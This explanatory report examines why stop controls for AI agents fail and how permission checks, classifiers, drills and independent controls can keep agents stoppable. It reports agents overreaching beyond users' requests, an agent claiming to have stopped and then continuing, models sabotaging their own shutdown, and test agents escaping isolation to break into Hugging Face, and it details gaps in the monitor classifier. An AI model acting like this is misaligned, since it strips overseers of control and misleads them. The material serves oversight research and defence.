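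Another setting aborts the run whenever a new message arrives. With that setting, Yue's question at 6:00 should have ended the run three minutes before her last message. But the setting would also interrupt useful work whenever a user added a detail, and the next run could have started from the same summary, which lacked her restriction.

OpenClaw's developers had a good reason to match only whole messages. "Stop forwarding invoices to Anna" is an ordinary instruction, and a program that halted at every "stop" would be a nuisance. But the rule was so strict that one of the program's automated tests checked that "stop please" would not count as a stop command. The rule therefore worked less well for someone who was watching their email disappear and hadn't memorised the list.

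The developers added fourteen stop phrases, including two of Yue's almost word for word. At first they still excluded "do not do that", but the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) include it, along with stop words in other languages. A message such as "stop deleting my email" would still not match.

Users also have to keep up with changes to the list. The word "wait" ended a run in February, but the current documentation no longer includes it. An early FAQ entry, *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, gave "/abort" as an alternative to "/stop", but a test in the February code required that "/abort" not be treated as a request to stop. "/abort" may have worked earlier, or the FAQ may have been wrong from the start.

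### Two stop controls with different reach

In February, "/stop" ended the current run, cleared the messages waiting behind it and stopped any subagents (helper agents) the main agent had started. It was not guaranteed to end background processes, which are programs an agent starts and leaves running. Those needed a separate kill command, which the user asks the agent to run, according to the current documentation. The user therefore again relies on the model to read a message and act on it, though the main run should be over by then.

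According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, an agent may by default have five active subagents, each of which may have five of its own. Two levels alone allow thirty, of which eight run at once while the rest wait. Sending "/stop" in the chat cancels the whole tree and clears the queue. In February, the Stop button in OpenClaw's browser interface used a different command. Under the current rules, that command cancels subagents only if it names a particular run. If "/stop" cannot end everything, OpenClaw reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, which is more useful than a plain confirmation.

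The how-to site All Things How warns that people confuse "/stop" with a separate command that shuts down the Gateway, the central process OpenClaw uses to run its agents. It also says OpenClaw can ignore a stop command from a sender who is not on its list of approved users.

Killing the Gateway may not stop the work permanently either. When the Gateway restarts, recently interrupted subagents resume automatically from their saved conversations, even if someone killed the process outright. Yue's last resort was to kill every process on the host, which under the current rules would stop such subagents only until the Gateway started again. However, OpenClaw stops reviving a subagent after several revivals in quick succession.

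### How recovery features undo a stop

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the same conflict between recovery and stopping. In its basic form, it runs one conversation in one terminal window. Pressing Esc cancels the current turn (the work that follows a user's message), and closing the window ends the session. According to *agent view*, a separate program called the supervisor keeps background sessions running after the user closes the window. Typing "/exit" in a background session, or pressing Ctrl+C twice at an empty prompt, disconnects the user but leaves the agent working. The user has to type "/stop" to end the session.

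The supervisor also restarts, or respawns, a session that exits unexpectedly. It therefore has to distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop, although in both cases all that has happened is that a process has ended. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed background agents "resurrecting after being stopped", and its release notes described stopping one from the task panel as permanent from then on. In early July Anthropic fixed another way for stopped work to return, in which the command "claude stop" had no lasting effect if it "raced a background-agent respawn". In a race, two operations overlap and the result depends on their timing. The note gives no details, but a fault of this kind could unfold as follows:

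1. A session crashes, and the supervisor decides to restart it.
2. The user types "claude stop", and the program ends whatever it finds of the session.
3. The supervisor finishes the restart it had already begun, without checking whether anyone has stopped the session in the meantime.

The next release fixed a bug that made background sessions repeat a turn after the user had cancelled it with Esc. According to Anthropic, this happened when a session stalled and the supervisor respawned it. Presumably the saved record included the user's request but not the cancellation, so the new process treated the request as unfinished. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notes, describes a similar problem in cloud sessions, where a reply that someone had stopped at a permission prompt ran again after a restart. MCAS on the 737 MAX could also restart seconds after a pilot had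 interrupted it.

Anthropic had good reason to build automatic recovery, because users want their work to survive accidental interruptions. The release that fixed the repeated turns also fixed background sessions that silently stopped partway through a turn after the computer had been asleep. The previous release fixed a Linux fault that made the background service kill itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds. But each new recovery mechanism has to distinguish deliberate stops from accidental ones, and the engineer who adds it may be thinking mainly about crashes.

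### Timers, and keys with nothing to cancel

Other faults arose because a familiar key affected too little of the running work. In February 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug in which Esc and Ctrl+C did nothing when background agents were running but the main conversation was idle. The keys probably applied only to the main conversation, where there was nothing to cancel. Two presses within three seconds now kill all the background agents. In June it also fixed a bug in which both keys failed while the "/share" command was uploading.

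Scheduled work can also continue after a user tries to stop it. Claude Code's "/loop" command repeats a task, and the agent waits for a scheduled wake-up between rounds. No turn is in progress during the wait, so a key that cancels only the current turn has no effect, and the work resumes at the next wake-up. In April, Anthropic changed Esc to cancel pending wake-ups and listed the change as an improvement to the loop command rather than a bug fix.

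In November Anthropic (2026) changed a related default for self-paced loops, in which the agent decides when the next round begins. If the agent finished a round without scheduling another, the program used to schedule one anyway. Now the loop ends, much as a remote-controlled machine stops when it loses its signal. Users can restore the old behaviour with a setting.

After another November change, when one agent messages a background agent that is busy with a command, the program moves the command into the background so that the message arrives sooner. An order to stop therefore reaches the recipient earlier, but the command it was meant to stop is still running.

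The evidence that these faults came from drift is weaker than it is for Knight Capital. Esc was adequate when an agent was a single conversation, but it did not stop work in the timers and background sessions that were added later. However, a one-line release note rarely identifies the change that introduced a fault, and some of the new features may never have had a working stop. The notes also do not show how often a fault occurred or how much harm it did. A company that publishes detailed notes will appear to have more faults than one that fixes them quietly, so counting entries is a poor way to compare products.

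### Stops that hang, arrive late or expire

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had comparable problems. OpenAI fixed a bug that could cause the interrupt request itself to hang. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes for a November 13 release that fixed a bug in which delayed stops interrupted a later turn. If a user cancels one turn and immediately starts another, the stop command may arrive after the first has ended and halt the second. To prevent this, each stop command has to specify which turn it is for, and the program must discard it once that turn is over. But a command that is too specific may miss a replacement process doing the same work.

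In an update on October 31, the Codex desktop app began asking users who reopened it after a quit or crash whether to resume an interrupted chat or keep it paused. Ten days later, it began automatically resuming chats that had been active in the past 24 hours and still counted as interrupted. Someone who quits the app because an agent is misbehaving could therefore restart the agent by reopening the app to see what it did. Cancelling the turn before quitting may prevent this. For users who didn't want the agent to resume, the question had been the only thing keeping it stopped. But most people who reopen the app after a crash probably do want their work back, so the question would have seemed like an unnecessary click to them.

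A stop command can also fail because it depends on the hung process to act on it. In the open-source agent Hermes, "/stop" set a flag that the agent was supposed to check as it worked. The developer teknium1 explained that a hung agent never checked the flag, so the chat stayed locked. The fix made "/stop" also remove the agent from the program's list of running agents. This let the user continue in the same chat, but it does not by itself end the hung work.

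### When the screen is wrong

Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, have described several stop problems on its forum, though these individual reports do not establish how common the problems are. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a user could not stop an agent by typing or by pressing the stop and cancel buttons. A reply pointed out that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then immediately begun another task, and called this a critical bug. The problem went away for one user after an update, but a later post reported the same behaviour in a newer version.

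The status display can be wrong in either direction. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, the editor showed finished subagents as still working, and "Stop All" had no effect because they were no longer running. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a reply explained that the "Stopped" label was usually a display error and that the subagent was still running. The reply advised against intervening because that could start a duplicate.

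*Stopped Chats Continue to Use Tokens and Try to Access Resources* describes another user, who stopped a chat, closed it and watched its recorded usage continue to rise. The usage figures showed more reliably than the chat window whether work had stopped, although they might have lagged behind it. Confirming a stop requires evidence other than the agent's own messages, such as the computer's list of running processes or the activity log of the account the agent was using.

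A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported a more basic problem in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*. The user found no working stop button while a command was running, and the program rejected a typed request to stop because it had not yet processed the previous message.

Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged their own shutdown. That is a separate problem from most of the faults described here, which were in the software around the model.

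### What a complete stop has to reach

Even one agent can leave work in eight places:

| Part | How it can outlast a stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model is still writing a reply that contains new commands | Cancel the request and discard the reply |
| Loop | The agent program calls the model again, or a supervisor restarts the program | End the program and record the stop where the supervisor will check |
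| Child processes | A command keeps running after the program that started it has gone | Kill the command and everything it started |
| Subagents | Each has its own loop and may have started others | Cancel the whole tree and block new ones |
| Queues | The next message or task starts when the current one ends | Clear the queue |
| Timers | Nothing is running yet, but a wake-up is due | Delete the timer |
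| Remote jobs | The work is on another computer | Cancel it there |
| Credentials | Anything the stop has missed can still act | Revoke them |

If the stop works for each of the eight parts 99% of the time, independently of the others, it works for all eight in about 92% of attempts. Roughly one stop in thirteen therefore leaves something running.

The order of shutdown also matters. If a user kills the child processes first, the loop may start new ones. It is usually better to stop whatever can create more work first (the supervisor, timers, queues and loops), then end the work already in progress. Claude Code shows why the second step is necessary. When a background session's process stops or restarts, the background commands and subagents it started carry over to the next process by default. A user can change this with a setting, and deleting the session ends everything it carried over.

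Remote jobs are easy to forget because the agent may have started them indirectly. When a background session has changed code in its own separate copy of a project, Claude Code instructs it to save the work and, if the project has a remote repository, upload it there. In many companies an upload automatically starts tests, and sometimes a release, on other computers, and these continue after the agent is stopped.

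In an emergency it may be best to revoke credentials first, because that can limit several parts of a system at once without anyone having to find each one. Perez calls this a hard stop, in contrast to a soft stop, which reduces a system's permissions or its access to tools. Yue could have tried withdrawing her agent's access to the Gmail account from her phone, through the account's settings. That should have prevented further deletions, regardless of which phrases OpenClaw recognised or whether the agent read her messages.

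Revoking credentials has drawbacks. Claude Code's background sessions use the same stored login as the user's ordinary sessions, so revoking it would interrupt both. Giving each agent its own credential avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep track of them all. A command may also have copied a credential that nobody expected it to use. In June Anthropic added a setting that prevents commands in a sandbox, a restricted part of the system, from reading files that contain credentials. Revoking access to an email account also does not stop a program that is deleting files on the agent's own computer.

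Several of the faults in Claude Code appeared only when a process restarted. Testing a stop only until the screen goes quiet would miss them, so the test should also include restarting the program and waiting until any timers would have fired.

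## Claude Code 2025–2026: from approving each action to letting the agent run

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before most file changes and most shell commands, and waited for an answer. The agent therefore stopped regularly without anyone having to use the stop commands, which proved unreliable in 2026. Many users turned the requests off, and in August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default instead. The company's tests suggest that users had mostly stopped reading the requests, and that the check blocks many more dangerous commands than users did. With the check, however, the agent no longer waits for a person to answer before it continues.

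### What a permission prompt stops

An action waiting at a permission prompt has not begun, so refusing it leaves nothing to undo. The prompt works like a pre-trade check on a stock order, except that a person does the checking instead of software. If the user is away, the agent stops at its next request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* treats this as a drawback, because users could not start a large task "and walk away".

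Anthropic documents several ways to have fewer prompts:

| Setting | Who or what decides | If the user leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, before most actions | The agent waits at the next prompt |
| Allow-rule | The user, once, for all matching commands | Matching commands keep running |
| Sandbox | The operating system, which limits what a command can reach | Work continues within those limits |
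| Auto mode | A second AI model, before each potentially risky action | Work continues |
| Bypass mode | Nobody, with a few exceptions | Work continues |

According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic counted 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox.

An allow-rule can permit more than the user intends. A user tired of approving test scripts may allow every command that runs Python. The agent can then write a Python script that deletes files and run it without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

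Autonomy creep is the gradual growth of what an automated system may do without a person's approval. Claude Code's users expanded its autonomy one rule at a time, usually to avoid a prompt they had already answered, whereas Boeing expanded MCAS's powers in a formal redesign. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

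### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. To protect privacy, Claude classified the conversations and staff did not read them.

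Among people who had signed up since September 19, 2025, newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling.

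Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes this as a sign of active monitoring.

That is plausible, but the figures would look similar even if experienced users watched no more closely than beginners. In manual mode, a user can stop an action by refusing it, which presumably does not count as an interruption. Without the prompts, the user has to interrupt to stop the same action. The study also measures interruptions per turn, not per minute. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, they interrupt no more often per minute of work. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, so these heavy users may have worked differently from the start.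 Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users mostly interrupted the agent for reasons other than an emergency. In a sample of 500,000, they stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The study did not measure how many of those turns went wrong, so it is unclear whether users should have interrupted more often.

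### An automatic check becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026 as an option for some customers and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run unchecked. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass clears most actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders those the first one flags.

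When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. On October 22 it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans, although the safety data in the announcement came only from Claude Code. By November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, with some exceptions, including organisations that handle health records under special settings.

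The August announcement also showed how far users had already gone without it:

- They approved 97% of permission prompts.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- These included 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules for languages such as Python, which in practice allow almost as much.

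The 97% approval rate alone does not prove that people were careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did object when they had something substantial to judge. Many of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety.

Auto mode adds protection for people who had already disabled the prompts. While on, it suspends their broadest allow-rules and checks risky actions in sessions that would otherwise have run in bypass mode. Anthropic says auto mode blocked deletions inside the company that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. But Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

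### One dangerous command per tester

To compare the check with human review, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

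The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, about 5%, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

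The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, the term Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* uses for people paying less attention as they keep clicking "approve". If the testers were typical, the prompts were a weak safeguard even at the start of a session, and grew weaker as people got into the habit of approving.

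The test has several limitations. Testers in a mock project have no real files or customers to lose, which could make them less careful than they are at work, though knowing they are being evaluated could have the opposite effect. Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product, and promotes longer runs as a benefit in its announcement. The planted commands were also the kind the classifier is built to recognise.

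With so many testers, chance is very unlikely to have moved the 13.6% by more than about two percentage points. But each person faced only one planted command, so the experiment could not test whether people become more careful after a mistake, or notice a problem that unfolds over several steps. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest.

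Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is consistent with the earlier evidence, but people chose their own mode and may use manual mode for riskier work. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session.

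These doubts would not easily offset the gap on the main test, where people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Auto mode would let through as many in total only if its users ran about eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted only about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wanted more independent evidence on attacks.

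### Permissions the user never spelled out

The results look much worse when the danger depends on something the user left out. In one benchmark task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't specify that they mean only their own files. The agent also tries to delete a colleague's files, using an ordinary-looking command with the wrong target.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks of this sort. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing project files. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, but those were a different mix of actions, so the two results do not contradict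 each other.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test three products. Each check judged the actions proposed by its own agent:

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
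| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the limits to the requests, the checks approved 8% to 26% of the same actions. When the agents started again with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

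Asking a person helps most here, because the user knows whose files they meant. Auto mode's check misses 13 of 24 such actions. If its users run about twice as many of them, it has no advantage, even over people who catch nothing.

But knowing the limit does not help if people fail to apply it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent work. In most cases where the agent overreached, a person had explicitly approved the action (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than approving each action or using an automated reviewer.

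### Watching for something rare

Users of other coding agents are inattentive to permission requests too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used various coding agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their diligence in such surveys. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a smaller group in which only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

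The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial control rooms. Automating the routine work leaves people to watch for rare failures and deprives them of the practice they need to handle them. She cited vigilance research which found that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

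Bainbridge's argument supports Anthropic's case against approval prompts, because a person approving hundreds of harmless requests is watching for a rare harmful one. It applies equally to auto mode, where the person supervising the agent is also waiting for a rare failure and has even less to do in the meantime. In its February study, Anthropic advised against laws that require a person to approve every action. It concluded that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", but a user in that position may still not notice when intervention is needed.

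Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice hidden faults in an agent's code. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The code passed the automatic tests, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

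In other tasks the fault was obvious because the code failed its tests. Participants who had just seen such a failure caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task. When they completed one trouble-free task in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax again. Participants did better in the second half of the session, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. They were reviewing finished code, so the experiment does not show how quickly they would have stopped an agent mid-task.

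### Blocking an action and halting a run

The classifier can block a command, but the agent then tries something else and the run continues. Ending the run still takes a person with a working stop command. In late August, Willison (2026) described a security researcher's tests of auto mode. In a few runs, auto mode let a harmful process start and then blocked the agent's attempt to end it.

A run can also go wrong without any action that the classifier would block. Suppose an agent misunderstands a task and makes four mistaken edits a minute to a project's files. In manual mode, the agent waits at the first prompt if the user has left. In auto mode, a user who comes back after 45 minutes finds 180 bad edits, none of which the classifier has reviewed. Version control may make the edits easy to reverse, but the user has lost the chance to notice the mistake after the second edit.

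Auto mode now also "nudges" Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, according to Anthropic's documentation. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, and Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. But when Claude does ask a question, the program no longer carries on by default if nobody answers, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, a copy of the company's July release notes.

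Anthropic also removed a stop from unattended runs, which have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic said that it ended such a run after the classifier blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total, to guard against an agent that kept trying to do something the user would not want. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, a blocked action did not run but the agent kept working. False alarms may explain the change. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so a run of 5,000 harmless actions would reach twenty blocks on average, and ending it could waste hours of good work. But the limit was most useful in unattended runs, because nobody was watching them. These runs do now start in manual mode by default, and in that mode the program refuses any action that needs approval unless it was approved in advance.

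In a terminal, Claude Code's auto mode and bypass mode both ask the user before running a command that the program recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, the program refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. Users of bypass mode can now turn off this prompt as well, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS".

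## Keeping agents stoppable: drills, independent controls and legal duties

A permission check can block a dangerous command, but once an AI system is doing harm, someone has to stop it. Perez examined about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of them, and in 972 of those (80%), nothing stopped the system.

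Withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. Nothing interrupted the robot during the accident, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Of the 241 systems that did stop, companies withdrew 76, government agencies halted 58, courts halted 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

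Perez also asked what was missing in the other cases. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In 632, a way to stop the system was possible but nobody had it; 506 of these lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. Legal authority was missing in 83% of cases involving informational harms, while technology was missing in 80% of those involving physical harms and 86% of those involving agentic systems.

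That last figure is based on 35 incidents. The study defines an agentic system as one that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, which includes driverless cars. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents, so this is weak evidence about email or coding agents.

### What the incident count can and cannot support

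The database contains only reported cases. Stops that prevent harm rarely make the news, so people may well stop more than 20% of all harmful AI systems.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately. In 80% of incidents they agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez then rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were hard or high-stakes, and changed the coding of five. The main result holds up fairly well despite these doubts, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop.

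The split between legal and technical gaps depends more on how the cases were coded. The coding instructions classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone could reasonably call those cases technical, since nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Technical gaps would then outnumber legal ones by 375 to 257.

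The study also has no separate category for the case that matters most for engineering drift, in which someone tries a stop and it fails, as when Summer Yue's messages did not stop OpenClaw. Its categories cover only stops that were used, unused, missing or impossible. The study therefore cannot show how many stops had once worked and then decayed.

### Drills

An operator can find out whether a stop works by trying it. *Emergency Response*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large systems reliable, describes a planned test that exposed a faulty rollback procedure. Engineers wanted to find hidden dependencies on a test database, one of a hundred databases, so they blocked all access to it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test at once, but the rollback failed because they had never tried the procedure in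 a test environment. They restored access within an hour by a different method that they had already tested.

Stopping the test relied on a rollback procedure that nobody had checked. Google now requires engineers to test the rollback thoroughly before such a large exercise, and it repeats the database test periodically in case the flaw returns. The exercise also showed that staff were not following an incident-handling procedure introduced a few weeks earlier, and that not everyone knew about it.

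On another occasion, Google's engineers had to halt their own automation. A program for retiring small server sites ran twice on the same site, and the second time it passed on an empty list. The machine database interpreted the empty list as every machine at every such site, and the automation began erasing their disks. (Cloudflare's address-deleting task had much the same bug in 2026.) Without needing to find the bug first, the engineers on call disabled all of their team's automation and soon froze other automation and maintenance work. Larger sites took over the traffic within an hour, but rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days.

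A successful drill shows only that the stop worked that day, and people forget procedures they do not practise. During a third emergency, Google's backup tools for reaching its systems worked, but engineers needed to know them better and test them more often.

The software also changes. The proof-test arithmetic for Buncefield's switch measures time in years, which suits a device that wears out. A stop for an AI agent is more likely to break when someone updates the agent program, which may happen every few days. Suppose a company installs 52 updates a year and one in a hundred breaks the stop. After a year without a drill, there is about a 41% chance that the stop no longer works. With a drill every three months, that chance peaks at about 12%. An automatic test before each update could catch many of these faults. Full drills would still be needed to check, for example, whether staff can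 find the control and have permission to use it.

Drills can do harm, as the database test did, so it makes sense to run them first on a copy of the system, then on a few live agents, and only then on all of them. Google argues that some risk is worth accepting because a failure is easier to handle when the best engineers are watching than at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

### Controls the agent cannot reach

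The controls in a drill should work whatever the model does. In the shutdown experiments that Perez cites, most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's message. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out research priorities and principles for managing AI agents, calls for developers to put shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning.

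Each of these controls stops only part of the work:

| Control | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New actions in the accounts they open | Work on the agent's own computer and jobs that another service has already accepted |
| Cut its network access | New requests to other systems | Local commands and jobs on other computers |
| End its processes | The agent program and its commands on that computer | Remote jobs, copies elsewhere and anything a supervisor restarts |
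| Stop the model from answering | New decisions by the model | Commands it has already issued |
| Cut the power | All work on that computer | All work elsewhere |

Cutting the power may also damage the logs that investigators need afterwards.

Whoever runs the agent usually controls its credentials. The model's provider can stop it from answering, and a data centre or utility controls the power, as Perez points out. Combining these controls stops more of the work, but an operator who cuts the network first may lose the connection needed to end the processes, unless they also have an out-of-band channel of the kind that failed at Facebook.

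Agents may also have connections that nobody planned, and an operator cannot close a channel without knowing it exists. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared store of software components. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences before anyone knew where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez, who had listed six places where people can interrupt an agent, acknowledges that this incident revealed another, the channel between agents.

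### Who may start it again

An emergency stop on a machine holds until a person resets it. An agent needs an equivalent because its supervisor, the program that restarts it when it exits, could otherwise undo a stop. The stop command could save a lasting record before ending any process, and the supervisor would check for that record before every restart. Only a named person could clear the record. A crash leaves no such record, so automatic recovery from crashes would still work.

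Whoever clears the record should have some evidence that the fault is gone. The FAA's grounding order after the two 737 MAX crashes set no return date, and airlines could fly the aircraft again only after making the changes the agency specified. Perez found no comparable rule in AI law establishing who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. A company can still follow such a sequence voluntarily. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it could not separate the foreign users whom the US government had ordered it to exclude from its other users. It restored access in stages after training a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to.

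A more cautious design makes stopping the default. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that would keep working only while someone periodically renews their authorisation. An operator could do something similar with an agent's credentials. If each credential expires after ten minutes unless a separate service renews it, refusing to renew it would stop any work that needs it within ten minutes, even work the stop command missed. The disadvantage is that a fault in the renewal service would stop every agent.

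### A drill with 200 agents

Suppose a company has 200 agents that update customer records, each making one change every two seconds. It runs a drill on a copy of the records. The person in charge chooses a time that the staff do not know in advance and tells the operator on duty to stop everything. Ten seconds after the operator sends the command, the control panel shows that all the agents have stopped. The log of changes shows what happened next:

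| Agents | What happened | Changes after the command |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | They halted at an even pace over ten seconds and stayed halted | 475 |
| 8 | They halted too, but the supervisor respawned them after 30 seconds, and they ran until staff revoked their credentials at five minutes | 1,100 |
| 2 | They were waiting for remote jobs, which continued for 20 minutes under a separate login, each making one change a second | 2,400 |

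The stop worked for 95% of the agents, but the other ten accounted for 88% of the changes. Cutting the command's time from ten seconds to five would prevent only about 250 of the 3,975 changes, whereas keeping the eight agents from restarting would prevent 1,080.

The supervisor therefore needs to check for a recorded stop. The company also needs a list of the remote jobs its agents have started and a tested way to cancel them. A time limit would help if cancelling failed. With a limit of two minutes per job, the two jobs could have made at most 240 changes between them.

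The company then has to repeat the drill, because a repair can introduce a new fault. If all 200 agents now halt within ten seconds and stay halted, they make about 500 changes after the command. The company can use that result as a baseline for later drills.

Suppose that six months and many updates later, every agent still stops, but the last one takes 25 seconds. The agents make about 1,250 changes in that time, and something has slowed the stop, perhaps a longer queue or an extra security check. If the company treats the slower result as a defect that someone must explain and fix, rather than a pass, it can catch drift while the stop still works.

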